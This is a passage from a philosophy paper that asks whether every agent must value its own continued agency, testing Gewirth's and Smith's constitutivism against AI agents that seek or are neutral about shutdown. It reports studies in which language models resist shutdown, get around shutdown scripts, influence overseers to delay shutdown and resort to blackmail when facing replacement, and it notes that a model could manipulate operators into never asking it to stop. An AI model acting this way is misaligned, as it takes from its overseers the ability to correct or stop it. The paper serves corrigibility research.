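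Indifference matters more to the until-done version, which says that an agent must value its agency as a means until it reaches its goal. The indifferent agent may have unfinished work, yet it won't spend anything to prevent a press that would end that work. But it pays for the generator, so it does value its continued agency as a means. It is therefore a counterexample only to the stronger claim that an agent must protect its agency against every threat. The constitutivist has a good reply to this counterexample too. The correction makes being off after a press just as good for this agent as carrying on, and an agent doesn't need to protect the means to an end when losing them leaves it no worse off.

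A constitutivist could also call the agent defective, but so could someone who rejects constitutivism, since building an arm to press a button because a coin has landed badly is foolish on most accounts of rationality. However, this fault comes from the way Soares and colleagues calculate the correction. If reasoning about causes removed the fault, the agent could still be neutral about the button.

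### Ties and gaps

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally which agents would try neither to cause nor to prevent the pressing of their shutdown buttons. His answer depends on a distinction between two ways of having no preference.

An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, slightly improving one option will make it prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, a slight improvement may not create a preference. Someone offered a choice between two ten-pound notes is indifferent, because adding a penny to either would make her prefer it. Someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a gardener probably has a preferential gap, because raising the gardener's pay by a pound a month wouldn't settle the matter. An agent with complete preferences has no preferential gaps,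 so it is indifferent wherever it lacks a preference.

Thornley's first theorem, discussed earlier for agents that would rather be off, also implies that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and doesn't mind tampering in itself. An agent that meets these assumptions can be relied on to leave the button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed.

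The second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences is rarely indifferent between a short life and a long one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its life may be short or long, and in either it may discover from 0 to 5 facts, so there are 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. Between lives of the same length, it prefers more facts. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4. If we add a fact to the short life, the agent must prefer the short life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, which makes at most 6 ties. In at least 30 pairs, the agent prefers one life to the other, and so may have a reason to tamper with the button.

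The third theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences and even slight patience will, in some cases, accept less now to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Exact indifference between staying on and being shut down doesn't prevent this, because the agent will give something up to get either option as soon as that option becomes slightly better.

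Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Similarly, an AI that cares what people want might prefer to keep running until asked to stop, and then prefer to stop, partly because the request is evidence that something is going wrong. That may well be true of many agents, and it weakens the case for expecting them to resist shutdown. But such an agent is not a counterexample to constitutivism, because it still values continuing to run, even though it gives more weight to something else.

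### Lives of equal length

Thornley avoids this problem by giving up completeness. His agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers learning 5 facts to 4 if both lives are short or both are long, but it has no preference between any short life and any long one, even if the long life has 5 facts and the short life has none. If its preferences are transitive, these are gaps in its preferences rather than ties, because improving one of two tied lives would make the agent prefer it, and here no improvement does.

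Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference between two options won't give anything up just to make one of them more likely, since a lack of preference doesn't by itself guarantee this. For example, in one of the prompts that he and his co-authors later used to test language models, a model is drafting a speech. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will be shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40 per cent chance that it will be shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but its drafts will then score only 3 or 8. This would raise its expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would change the chances. Thornley's agent compares the scores for each length of life separately, finds that it would do worse in both cases (3 against 4, and 8 against 9), and leaves the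 chances alone.

This neutrality goes further than the indifferent agent's. If the length of a life is the time until something stops the agent for good, a power failure shortens it just as pressing the shutdown button does, and the agent won't give anything up to avoid either. Although the agent is neutral about how long it runs, it values its powers while it runs. It will therefore give something up to avoid damage that would leave it running but less capable, because that damage makes a life of the same length worse.

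The until-done version faces a serious problem here. An agent that wants to discover facts, and has many left to discover, won't give up anything to get more time to discover them. A constitutivist could redescribe the goal as discovering as many facts as possible *in whatever time there is*. The goal would then be one of the conditional projects that Regan discusses, like worshipping a god for as long as one lives. Shutdown could never leave such a goal unreached, but the until-done version would no longer give the agent any reason to keep existing. The present version is unaffected, because the agent needs its powers for whatever it is doing now.

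The agent might still value its continued agency, since people often have gaps in their preferences between things they value highly. The woman who can't choose between nursing and gardening, for example, may love both. But she would prefer one of the jobs if it became good enough, whereas this agent never forms a preference between a longer and a shorter life, even when the longer one contains everything in the shorter one and more. If the agent does value the additional time, that value has no influence on what it chooses.

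### Whether an agent can have gaps

Thornley's agent violates completeness, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, so it is not coherent in the decision theorist's sense, and no single utility function describes it. The shutdown-seeking agent does satisfy the axioms. A constitutivist might therefore say that being neutral about length keeps Thornley's agent from being a proper agent.

Gaps in an agent's preferences don't seem to disqualify it from being an agent, since very few people would be agents if they did. Thornley's agent has plenty of preferences to act on. Within a life of any given length, it can do one thing rather than another because it wants facts and believes that doing so will produce them, which is all that the Humean account of action requires. It may settle on a length at random, but a person who can't rank two jobs and takes one of them has still chosen it.

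A better objection is that gaps leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose it can have a short life with 4 facts, and someone offers to swap this for a long life with 5. It has no preference, so it may accept. It may then swap that for a short life with 3 facts, which is worse by its own standards than what it started with. The agent can protect itself by following a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. This appears to answer the objection, though it makes the agent's choices depend on its history as well as its current options, which some decision theorists dislike. An agent without the rule would be imprudent but still an agent, so the objection supports only the reply that the agent is defective.

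### Training for neutrality

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to train agents to have this pattern of preferences. Their simplest agents move around a small grid collecting coins of different values. The game ends after a set number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays the end. An agent that gets an ordinary reward for coins learns to press the button whenever the longer game offers a larger reward.

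Cullen and colleagues instead had the agent play each grid 32 times in a row, and gave it less reward for choosing a game length it had already chosen often. They divided the value of the coins it collected by the most it could have collected in a game of that length. They then multiplied the result by λ raised to the power *a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *i* is the number of the current game, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long game in its first two attempts has its reward multiplied by 0.9 for a third long game and by about 1.11 for a short one. The agent does best by varying the length and collecting as much as it can in each game.

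On grids not seen in training, the agents with the ordinary reward always chose the same length for a given grid, scoring 0 for neutrality. Agents trained on the new reward with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77, where 1 is an even split between two lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available at the length they chose, 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept these agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

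Thorstad points out that this second measure ignores the coins an agent misses by choosing a short game. He compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not having paid whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The loss has no upper limit, since a longer game can contain any number of extra coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. The loss may be a serious drawback for a designer, but it is what one would expect of an agent that doesn't value its continued agency even as a means, which is the kind of agent at issue in the constitutivist's claim.

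Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the same choice. With the ordinary reward, it chose the longer game in all 1,000 test prompts. With the new reward, it chose the longer game 436 times and the shorter 564 times, and always took the best coin available for the length it chose. The longer game was worth more in every prompt, by varying amounts. A merely indifferent agent would prefer one game in most of these prompts, so the results look more like a preferential gap.

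They then let the model delay its shutdown by influencing a human overseer, which cost it coins whatever the length. The model with the ordinary reward did so in 91 per cent of 100 prompts, and the model with the new reward in 47 per cent. The drop is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because a neutral agent should never pay that cost, and a model that had learned to answer at random would pay it about half the time.

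A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* contains a better test, with two larger models and 500 prompts like the one about the speech.

| Model | Average probability of interfering with shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where interfering was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, then 0.30 | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, then 0.23 | 53%, then 0% |

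Both models' final figures are well below one half, so random answering can't explain them, but they are also well above zero, where a fully neutral agent's would be. In a further set of prompts, interfering with shutdown improved the score for every length, so a neutral agent should have interfered. Qwen tended to, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may have learned to leave anything related to shutdown alone, which is different from not caring how long it runs.

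### What choices can show about values

Cullen and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. This suits their purpose, since safety depends on what agents do. On this definition, varying the length of its games is enough for a model to have no preference about length.

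A constitutivist can reasonably ask for more evidence that the model is neutral. Training rewarded the model for varying its choices, so a model that wanted long games, or simply wanted reward, might have learned to vary them too. The model's explanations don't help much. In one sample answer it chose the long game and called pressing the button optimal, and in another it chose the short game and said that pressing would bring no immediate advantage. Each time it gave its choice first and seems to have fitted the explanation to it. Neither explanation mentions being indifferent to the game's length.

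Behaviour can better distinguish final from instrumental value. If an agent keeps running only for the sake of a task, it should have no reason to resist shutdown once the task is cancelled. Biyani and colleagues came close to testing this by inserting shutdown requests into recorded work. In 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. Of the six kinds of request, notices that the task had been cancelled had the highest compliance rate in all three settings. In the developers' sessions, models failed to comply with 0.3 per cent of these requests, against 2.7 per cent of plain instructions to stop. This suggests that the models were attached to the work rather than to running itself, although a cancelled task may also just be a clearer reason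 to stop.

Apparent resistance to shutdown can have more mundane causes. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of verifying who had sent a request, Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent on the harder tasks, and Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Thorstad describes an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which three leading models got around a shutdown script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time to keep solving mathematics problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained explicitly how to allow the shutdown.

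Compliance is just as hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to comply with genuine requests to stop, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that Biyani and colleagues had hidden in files it was reading. A model that stops for anybody may be obedient rather than neutral. Biyani and colleagues also note that an agent would pass all their tests if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

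With enough choices of the right kind, one could reasonably argue that some system doesn't value its continued agency. That would be evidence against the attitude version, but not against the commitment version, which isn't about what agents actually value.

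## Gewirth's argument applied to an agent that seeks its own end

Alan Gewirth set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The argument is a good test for a shutdown-seeking agent because it assumes little about what agents want. Gewirth begins with someone who acts for some purpose, whatever it is, and tries to show what that person must accept to avoid contradicting herself. If the argument works for every agent, it should work for one whose purpose is to be shut down.

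### The first stage

Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view, so the steps are in the first person.

1. I am doing X, by my own choice, for a purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. To act successfully for E, or for any other purpose, I need freedom and well-being.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.

In the second step, "good" means only that the agent thinks E is worth achieving, by whatever standards she has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a burglar, who thinks stealing is worthwhile in this sense. Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, says that the agent only needs a positive attitude towards E that is strong enough to move her to do X. She may even believe that, all things considered, she ought not to pursue E.

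Freedom here is control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health and mental balance. The next level is whatever keeps an agent's existing abilities from shrinking, such as not being the victim of theft or broken promises, and the highest is whatever expands them, such as education. Beyleveld calls all of these generic conditions of agency, meaning conditions whose loss would harm an agent's ability to pursue or achieve her purposes, whatever they are.

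The fourth step depends on a principle about means. On Beyleveld's account, someone who thinks she has to do X to achieve E ought to value X as much as E, or give E up. For example, a man who has to run to catch the last ferry can't sensibly keep the aim of catching it and refuse to run.

Gewirth goes on to argue that an agent who must have freedom and well-being must also hold that other people ought not to interfere with either, and so must claim a right to both. Since her only ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes, she must grant the same right to every other agent.

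### The argument in the shutdown-seeker's words

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to be permanently off, and it doesn't care how this happens. It is working on a task because its operators have promised to give it the shutdown button afterwards.

If the system acts at all, the statement "I am doing this task in order to be off" is true of it. Beyleveld's test for voluntary behaviour is whether the agent feels itself to be the cause of what it does. Many machines might fail this test, but we will assume that this one passes.

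"Being off is good." This is also true, because the agent thinks being off worth achieving.

In Gewirth's argument, the agent must accept the claim "To act successfully for this purpose, I need freedom and well-being." An agent that seeks its own shutdown does need its abilities to act successfully. If someone cut it off from its tools but left it running, it couldn't finish the task. It also has to be running to act. But the agent wants only to be off, and that can happen without its acting successfully. If lightning destroyed the machine halfway through the task, the agent would have everything it wanted even though its action had failed.

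A woman who gets up to let the cat in and finds that her husband has already done it hasn't let the cat in herself, but she has no reason to be disappointed, because the cat is in. With most goals we can ignore the difference between achieving a goal oneself and having it met, because destroying the agent would prevent both. But if an agent's goal is to be off, destroying it meets that goal even though it can no longer act.

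In Gewirth's argument, the agent concludes, "I must have freedom and well-being." This doesn't follow for an agent whose final goal is to be shut down, because well-being includes life, or whatever corresponds to life in a machine. Such an agent can conclude only, "As long as I am on, I must have the abilities I need to get myself turned off."

A Gewirthian might answer that every agent wants to succeed in its actions. If that means every agent wants to reach its ends *through its own action*, the shutdown-seeker would have to value staying on until it could act. But the first two steps don't imply this, and the woman with the cat shows that it isn't true of every agent. Beyleveld's definition of a generic condition contains the same ambiguity in the phrase "pursue or achieve", since a shutdown-seeker that is off has achieved its purpose even though it can no longer pursue any.

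### Why the inference fails

Regan finds the same fault in the argument by considering Joan, who wants to be dead. He first concedes that Gewirth is partly right about her, because even someone in Joan's position has a use for some of her powers. Some people who want to die can make that choice but are physically unable to act on it, and other people refuse to help them.

As Regan argues, it doesn't follow that Joan must value being alive, even though she would have no capacities otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that she has a 0.8 chance of reaching her goal if she is alive with her capacities, and a 0.1 chance if she is alive without them. Her capacities then have a value of 0.7 to her, because they add that much to her chance while she is alive. But the value of being alive as a means depends on how it compares with not being alive, when her chance is 1. Being alive therefore lowers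 her chance by at least 0.2.

The value of a means depends on what would happen without it. The inference from needing a means to valuing it holds when losing the means would leave the agent without what it wants, as it would for almost every goal people have. That may be why the step from needing life to valuing life looks so obvious. The inference fails for Joan because losing her life would itself give her what she wants.

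An agent that wants to *switch itself off*, like someone who wants to kill herself and not just to be dead, has to last until it can act. It would have a reason to protect itself from accidents and to stop its operators from shutting it down first.

The first stage of Gewirth's argument therefore has more force for an agent that wants to switch itself off, but only until it acts. Reaching its goal ends its agency, so having that goal can't commit it to wanting agency afterwards.

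### A project that ends with the agent

A defender of Gewirth might say that Joan and the shutdown-seeker are special cases, because their goal is to lose their agency, which Gewirth argues they must avoid. Regan's Zeke doesn't have this goal. He wants to worship Baal while he is alive, but because this project is conditional on his being alive, he doesn't want to live longer for its sake.

Death wouldn't give Zeke what he wants, as it would Joan, but it wouldn't frustrate him either, because his project is conditional. It guides what he does while he lives and doesn't count for or against his living longer. This is different from wanting it to be true that *if he is alive, he worships Baal*. His death would make that true, so if he wanted that and illness kept him from worshipping, he would have a reason to die.

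Regan thinks all of an agent's purposes could be conditional. He is willing to grant that every human being wants to avoid severe pain, but points out that a dead person avoids pain too, so the desire doesn't commit anyone to staying alive. He also notes that if Baal forbade suicide, Zeke would never kill himself but might not mind at all if something else killed him.

Zeke might even be content to lose his agency while he is still alive. Suppose Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements at certain times. Zeke could then let Baal's priests move his body through electrodes in his brain, and might prefer this because his own will could weaken and the priests never fall asleep. Regan accepts that Zeke would no longer be an agent, but says that Zeke might not care. Being an agent now doesn't commit him to valuing *remaining* one if he could do the same things without agency.

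A shutdown-seeking agent could be in much the same position. Suppose its operators offer to install a timer that is certain to turn it off on Friday, on condition that they disable its ability to choose until then. It would lose its agency several days before it reached its goal, but it would have no reason to mind, because the timer is more reliable than its own efforts.

### Gewirthian replies

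As Regan points out, Gewirth regards suicide as permissible, so he does not think that agents must always stay alive. Regan considers whether Gewirth might still hold that life has some value in itself, which other things can outweigh. This would be a version of the hidden-value reply. But if life had such a value, there should be limits on when suicide was permissible, and Regan finds no hint of any in Gewirth's text.

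Deryck Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) is the most thorough defence of the argument, and Gewirth fully endorsed its reconstruction. Yet Beyleveld explicitly says that the first stage doesn't require an agent to regard its agency as an end in itself. An agent may damage or end its agency without contradicting itself, provided that it understands and accepts the effect on its ability to act. The first stage therefore concludes that I ought to defend the conditions of my agency *unless I am willing to accept damage to my general capacity to act*.

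In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld looks back on this defence and adds that Gewirthians don't assume that agents want to remain agents. He also says that agents have no strict duties to themselves except to obey Gewirth's moral principle, whereas such duties are central to Kant.

With this condition in place, the shutdown-seeker can accept all of the first stage. It can agree that it would have to protect its capacities if it wanted to keep them, just as someone who doesn't want to go to Paris can agree that those who do should take the train. It also understands that it won't be able to do anything once it is shut down.

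Beyleveld thinks an agent that rejects the requirement would still be an agent, but would have misunderstood what it is to be one. This is a defect reply, not an exclusion reply. It seems fair against an agent that expects to finish a job after destroying every tool it needs, but the shutdown-seeker doesn't make that mistake.

Gewirth sometimes claims more. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he considers an agent whose life is threatened and who has exactly one available way to avoid the threat. He argues that the agent must accept that he ought to take it, because of "his commitment to maintaining his basic well-being". An agent could refuse only if he were not minimally rational or not "conatively normal", which concerns what moves him to act.

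If a fire were spreading towards the shutdown-seeker's machine and only the agent could turn on the sprinklers, it would see no reason to do so. Gewirth could reply that the agent isn't conatively normal. If he means that it lacks desires that agents usually have, he is right, but then his argument covers only agents with those desires. If he means that nothing moves it to pursue any purpose, he is wrong, since it has been working to get itself shut down. On either reading, the argument doesn't bind every agent.

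Gewirth's argument is stronger on interference. He reasons that if an agent ought to do X, it ought to be free to do X, and so other people ought not to stop it. Suppose X is finishing the task that will give the shutdown-seeker access to its shutdown button. The agent can accept this reasoning, and it has reason to object if someone disables it or gets rid of the button. Gewirth then concludes that other people ought not to interfere with the agent's basic well-being, because protecting that well-being was the agent's whole reason for doing X. The shutdown-seeker can't draw this conclusion, because it did X in order to be shut down.

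Similarly, Regan's Joan has reason to object to people who stop her from carrying out her plan, but this gives her no reason to object to her own death. Beyleveld allows for this difference by saying that an agent ought to defend the conditions of its agency from interference *against its will*. This covers leaving a shutdown-seeker on and helpless but not destroying it, because destruction is not against its will.

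In simulated companies, some language models have resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson argue that we should, where we can, treat anything that behaves like an agent as an agent, because wrongly denying its agency would violate its rights and wrongly granting it agency would not. A Gewirthian could apply this precaution to the models without supposing that they value survival for its own sake, since they might want to survive only to finish their work. If a system sought shutdown, the same precaution would count against keeping it on but not against turning it off, because an agent can waive the rights in question. People could still keep it on if that were necessary to protect more important goods of their own.

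### General capacities and longer lives

Gewirthians can also say that the necessary good is a general capacity to act, not a longer life. Gewirth describes freedom in "generic-dispositional" terms, as a standing ability that would serve many purposes besides the agent's present ones. If every agent must value its agency in this way, perhaps no agent can treat it as something to discard after achieving a single purpose.

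Regan tests this by asking whether Zeke, who values the freedom to worship Baal, must also value the freedom to worship a rival god, Marduk. Zeke need not value the legal freedom to worship Marduk, because states have often allowed the worship of one god and forbidden that of another. But the inner capacity to worship either god might be the same ability to do whatever one judges to be good.

Regan doubts that the capacity to choose to worship Baal is the same as the capacity to choose to worship Marduk. If Zeke's capacity for choice consists of his dispositions, then a disposition to worship Baal is different from a disposition to worship Marduk. If it consists only of a tendency to act on whatever dispositions he has, it is hard to see what Zeke would be valuing, because it is close to a truth of logic that someone disposed to do a thing will do it if nothing stops him. Freedom to worship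 Marduk also includes not being compelled to worship Baal, and Zeke might welcome that compulsion as protection against changing his mind.

This argument is more convincing about choice than about skill. An AI that can write software to earn its shutdown could hardly have that skill without being able to use it for many other purposes. But it might welcome being prevented from ever wanting anything except to be off. It would then value a general skill but not the freedom to use it for other ends.

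Even if Gewirth were right that an agent's capacities are general and indivisible, their breadth would not determine how long the agent must want to keep them. Someone who hires a van to move a sofa could also use it to move a piano, but she can still return it that evening. A Gewirthian therefore needs a further argument that the agent must care about the future.

Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, asks why an agent with particular purposes should claim the goods that agents in general need, and his answer is prudence. A prudent agent knows that she may have different purposes later and wants to be able to achieve those as well. She therefore thinks of herself as a long-term agent and wants to protect her control over her behaviour for the rest of her life. Bauhn takes this idea partly from Aristotle, for whom prudence concerns the good life as a whole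 and not just particular advantages.

This describes most people well, and it may be good advice for them. But the shutdown-seeker can reply that if it succeeds, it will have no later purposes, so none will go unfulfilled. Wanting control over one's behaviour for the rest of one's life is also different from wanting a long life.

The shutdown-seeker might acquire new purposes if its shutdown took a long time, for instance because its operators retrained it. But it need not care about those purposes now. As Regan argues, every agent regards the purposes it has as good, but it doesn't follow that every agent regards whatever purposes it might come to have as good. Zeke, for example, thinks that worshipping Marduk would be an abomination. He knows that he would think otherwise if he became a follower of Marduk, but this gives him no reason to protect his ability to become one.

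The same distinction counts against Bauhn's argument. He says that a prudent agent wants to succeed in her actions generally, and not only in her present purposes. This is a further desire, which an agent can lack. If prudence includes it, an agent can be good at choosing means to its ends without being prudent, and Bauhn's conclusion applies only to prudent agents.

One of Regan's examples suggests that few people put their general abilities first. Gewirth suggests that smoking isn't really good for an agent who prefers it, because general abilities matter more to her well-being than particular purposes do. But training to be a great dancer also leaves many other abilities undeveloped, and nobody thinks this is a reason to give up dancing. A Gewirthian could answer that the dancer loses only some of her options, while an agent that shuts down loses its ability to act at all. This difference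 is real, but Gewirth ranks life so high because agents need it for all their purposes, and a shutdown-seeker needs it only for as long as it has to work towards shutdown.

The defender can also argue that a rational agent knows it could be wrong about what is good, so perhaps it should keep the ability to act on a better judgement later. Regan discusses this using the example of Zelda, a tolerant worshipper of Baal. Zelda can imagine coming to believe in Marduk and wants to be free to follow him if she does. But she thinks the worship of another god, Dagon, is so degraded that she could come to it only through some terrible mistake. She admits that she might be wrong about Dagon, but she still believes she is right and thinks that if she ever changed her mind, it would more likely be an error than a discovery.

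The appeal to error has more force against the shutdown-seeker than against Zelda, because nobody can reverse a permanent shutdown. If the agent *believes* that being off is best, but isn't very sure, it may well have a reason to wait and think. That reason weakens as the agent becomes surer, and an agent that is sure enough could view a later wish to live as Zelda views Dagon. The first stage also covers agents that simply want something and have no belief about what is best that could be wrong.

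### The versions that survive

Gewirth's first stage concerns what agents are committed to valuing, not what they actually value, so it has no bearing on the attitude version of the claim. Smith defends the ideal version on other grounds. The table applies the remaining four versions to three agents. The last column assumes that Baal cares only about Zeke's movements and commands worship only while Zeke is alive.

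| Is the agent committed to valuing ... | Wants to be off | Wants to switch itself off | Zeke |
|---|---|---|---|
| its agency without end, for its own sake? (commitment) | No | No | No |
| its agency without end, as a means? (standing-means) | No | No | No |
| its agency until it reaches its goal, as a means? (until-done) | Only while its shutdown depends on what it does | Yes | No, since he need not mind dying |
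| its agency now, as a means? (present) | Yes, while it relies on its own action | Yes | Yes, unless the priests would move him |

Gewirth's first stage doesn't support the commitment version, and Beyleveld doesn't claim that it does. Gewirth's list of necessary goods seemed to support the standing-means version, but that version fails for all three agents.

The until-done version holds for an agent that wants to switch itself off, because that goal includes an action of its own. It fails for an agent that only wants to be off, as the example of the timer shows. A Gewirthian could repair it by saying that an agent must value its agency for as long as reaching its goal depends on it. This seems right, and it fits Beyleveld's principle about means, which covers only what an agent needs. But the repaired version lets an agent give up its agency before its goal is reached, if something else will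 bring the goal about.

The present version is the strongest of the four, though it also needs a qualification. An agent that does X for the sake of E believes that X makes E more likely, since otherwise it would have no reason to do X. It must therefore prefer being able to do X to being unable to do it, as long as nothing else changes. The shutdown-seeker has this preference while it works on its task. Its own destruction doesn't violate the preference, because destruction would also turn it off, so its abilities wouldn't be the only thing to change.

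## Michael Smith's ideal agent and the duty to preserve one's own capacities

Gewirth starts from what an agent wants, so a shutdown-seeking agent can follow his argument until its goal stops giving it a reason to go on. Michael Smith instead starts from what an agent is, and he thinks an agent that doesn't care about staying able to act is a worse agent, whatever its goals are. A shutdown-seeker can't answer him just by pointing to its goal, because Smith thinks an agent's goals can themselves make it a worse agent.

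### What makes an agent a good one

Smith takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea of a goodness-fixing kind, which is a kind of thing that comes with a standard for judging its members. A toaster is a device for browning bread, so a good toaster browns bread without burning it. The standard needn't be moral, since a good burglar is one who reliably steals without getting caught. Pebbles are not a goodness-fixing kind, because no pebble is better than another at being a pebble.

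Smith thinks agents are a goodness-fixing kind. An agent can know its world and realise its desires in it, so a good agent does both well, and an ideal agent does both fully and robustly. To do them fully, it must have these capacities whatever the world is like and whatever it happens to want. To do them robustly, it must not depend on luck, so it would still have and use its capacities if things had gone a little differently. (David Enoch, who criticises Smith's view in *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*, asks why anyone should care about the function of agency.)

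This standard matters to ordinary agents because, for Smith, an agent has reason to do whatever its ideal counterpart (the agent as it would be if it were ideal) would want it to do in its actual circumstances. The counterpart is an adviser rather than a model to copy. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines a man who cares only about pleasure and pain and would do best to eat an apple, but finds a chocolate more tempting. His ideal counterpart would eat the apple. But if the man could resist the chocolate only by causing himself a lot of pain, his counterpart would want him to eat the chocolate.

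A follower of Hume could accept all this and add that the ideal counterpart has the same final desires as the agent and differs only in knowing more and reasoning better. A shutdown-seeker's ideal counterpart would then also be a shutdown-seeker. Smith disagrees because he thinks an ideal agent must have certain final desires.

### From coherence to robustness

In 2013, Smith argued from coherence. The agent who wants to believe something whether or not it is true has a conflict between her two capacities, which Smith removes by giving her ideal counterpart a stronger desire not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge. He then compares someone who wants to believe something now, whatever the evidence, with someone who wants to believe it later. He thinks they are equally far from ideal, and concludes that being ideal now includes doing what one can to be ideal later.

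Smith applies the same reasoning to the capacity to realise desires. One of his examples is an agent who lays traps for her future self so that she can't act on a change of mind. An ideal agent would want not to interfere with her capacities, now or later, and to make sure that she still has them later. Smith then extends these desires to other people. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires, but she can affect both her own later ones and other people's, so Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for her to protect only her own.

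By 2025, Smith was relying on robustness instead. An agent's later self depends on what her earlier self does. If she still has her capacities today only because she happened not to want to ruin them yesterday, she doesn't have them robustly, since she could easily have wanted to and would then have lost them. Smith argues that something about being ideal must protect an ideal agent from losing her capacities this way. The simplest candidate is a pair of final desires, to have the capacities and not to interfere with their use. He adds self-control, so that the agent would look after her capacities even if she became apathetic or weak-willed.

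Other people can also ruin an agent's capacities or fail to help her develop them. Smith concludes that an agent can be ideal only among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. The 2013 argument didn't require other ideal agents.

For a shutdown-seeker, the most important change is in the strength of these desires. In 2013 they were "dominant", meaning they overrode all the ideal agent's other desires. In 2024 they were only "suitably strong", and the ideal agent had to balance them against its other desires. The 2025 version likewise gives everyone reasons to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do what they themselves want, and Smith accepts that the reason to do what they want sometimes outweighs the other two. The 2013 account therefore rules out an ideal agent choosing its own permanent shutdown,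 but the later ones may allow it.

### The missile

Smith assumes throughout that an ideal agent looks after her own future. Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, calls this assumption the robustness thesis. Lindeman (2019), in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, reports that he defines it as the claim that an ideal agent is equipped to stay ideal, as far as that is up to her.

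Bukoski objects that a thing can be good at its function without preserving itself. A good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target, and a missile that avoided its target to preserve itself would be a bad one. If agents also have a function, Smith has to explain why a good agent, unlike a good missile, must preserve itself. Otherwise, Bukoski argues, Smith has merely chosen the description of agency that makes moral requirements easiest to derive.

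Deliberation takes time, but as Bukoski points out, this shows only that an agent's capacities must last for a while. A missile also has to last for a while, until it reaches its target.

A shutdown-seeking agent resembles a missile, except that the agent's destruction is its final goal rather than a means to one. If Bukoski is right, a shutdown-seeking agent could be an ideal agent, and the claim that every ideal agent would value its continued agency would be false.

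### Work that is never finished

Lindeman accepts what Bukoski says about missiles, but points out that a missile's heat-seeking system still has to last until it has guided the missile to its target. She thinks that if something has a function, each of its capacities must last until it has done its part. She argues that an agent's capacities never finish doing their part, so the agent must always preserve them.

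Her argument uses the philosopher Kieran Setiya's distinction between telic and atelic activities. Telic activities aim at a point where there is nothing more to do. Telling a joke is telic because it is complete once you reach the punchline. Other activities, such as spending time with friends, are atelic, meaning that you can stop doing them but can't complete them. If realising one's desires is atelic, an agent never stops needing its capacities, so an ideal agent has to maintain them indefinitely.

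Realising a desire often looks telic, meaning that it has an endpoint. Someone who wants a peach can eat one, and then the desire is gone. Lindeman replies that an agent's function is to realise its final desires, not to get rid of them. People's final desires are for things like caring for their families, learning and staying healthy, and they can realise these desires every day without ending them. We can ask how far a missile was from its target when it went off course, but it makes no sense to ask how close someone was to finishing caring for her family when she died.

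This describes most human lives well. But the shutdown-seeker's only final desire is to be permanently off, and once it is off it has nothing more to do. Its progress can also be measured. If its operators have promised to open the safe after ten tasks and it has done nine, it is one task away from finishing. Lindeman's examples show that people have final desires they can never complete, but not that every possible agent does.

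### What sets an agent's function

Lindeman's reply might still work if an agent's function doesn't depend on what that particular agent wants. We can understand the function in two ways, with different consequences for a shutdown-seeker.

If each agent's own desires set its function, the shutdown-seeker's function is to get itself turned off. Like a good missile, an ideal shutdown-seeker would need to maintain its capacities only until its goal no longer depended on them. This is the repaired until-done version again, which a Gewirthian could also accept, and it gives the agent no reason to want a future after it has reached its goal.

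Suppose instead that the kind "agent" sets the function, so that every agent has the function of realising whatever desires it has or might come to have. A fire brigade has a general function of this sort, since its work isn't over when a fire is out. An ideal agent would similarly stay ready for desires it doesn't have yet. The ideal version of a shutdown-seeker would then have conflicting desires to be off and to keep its capacities.

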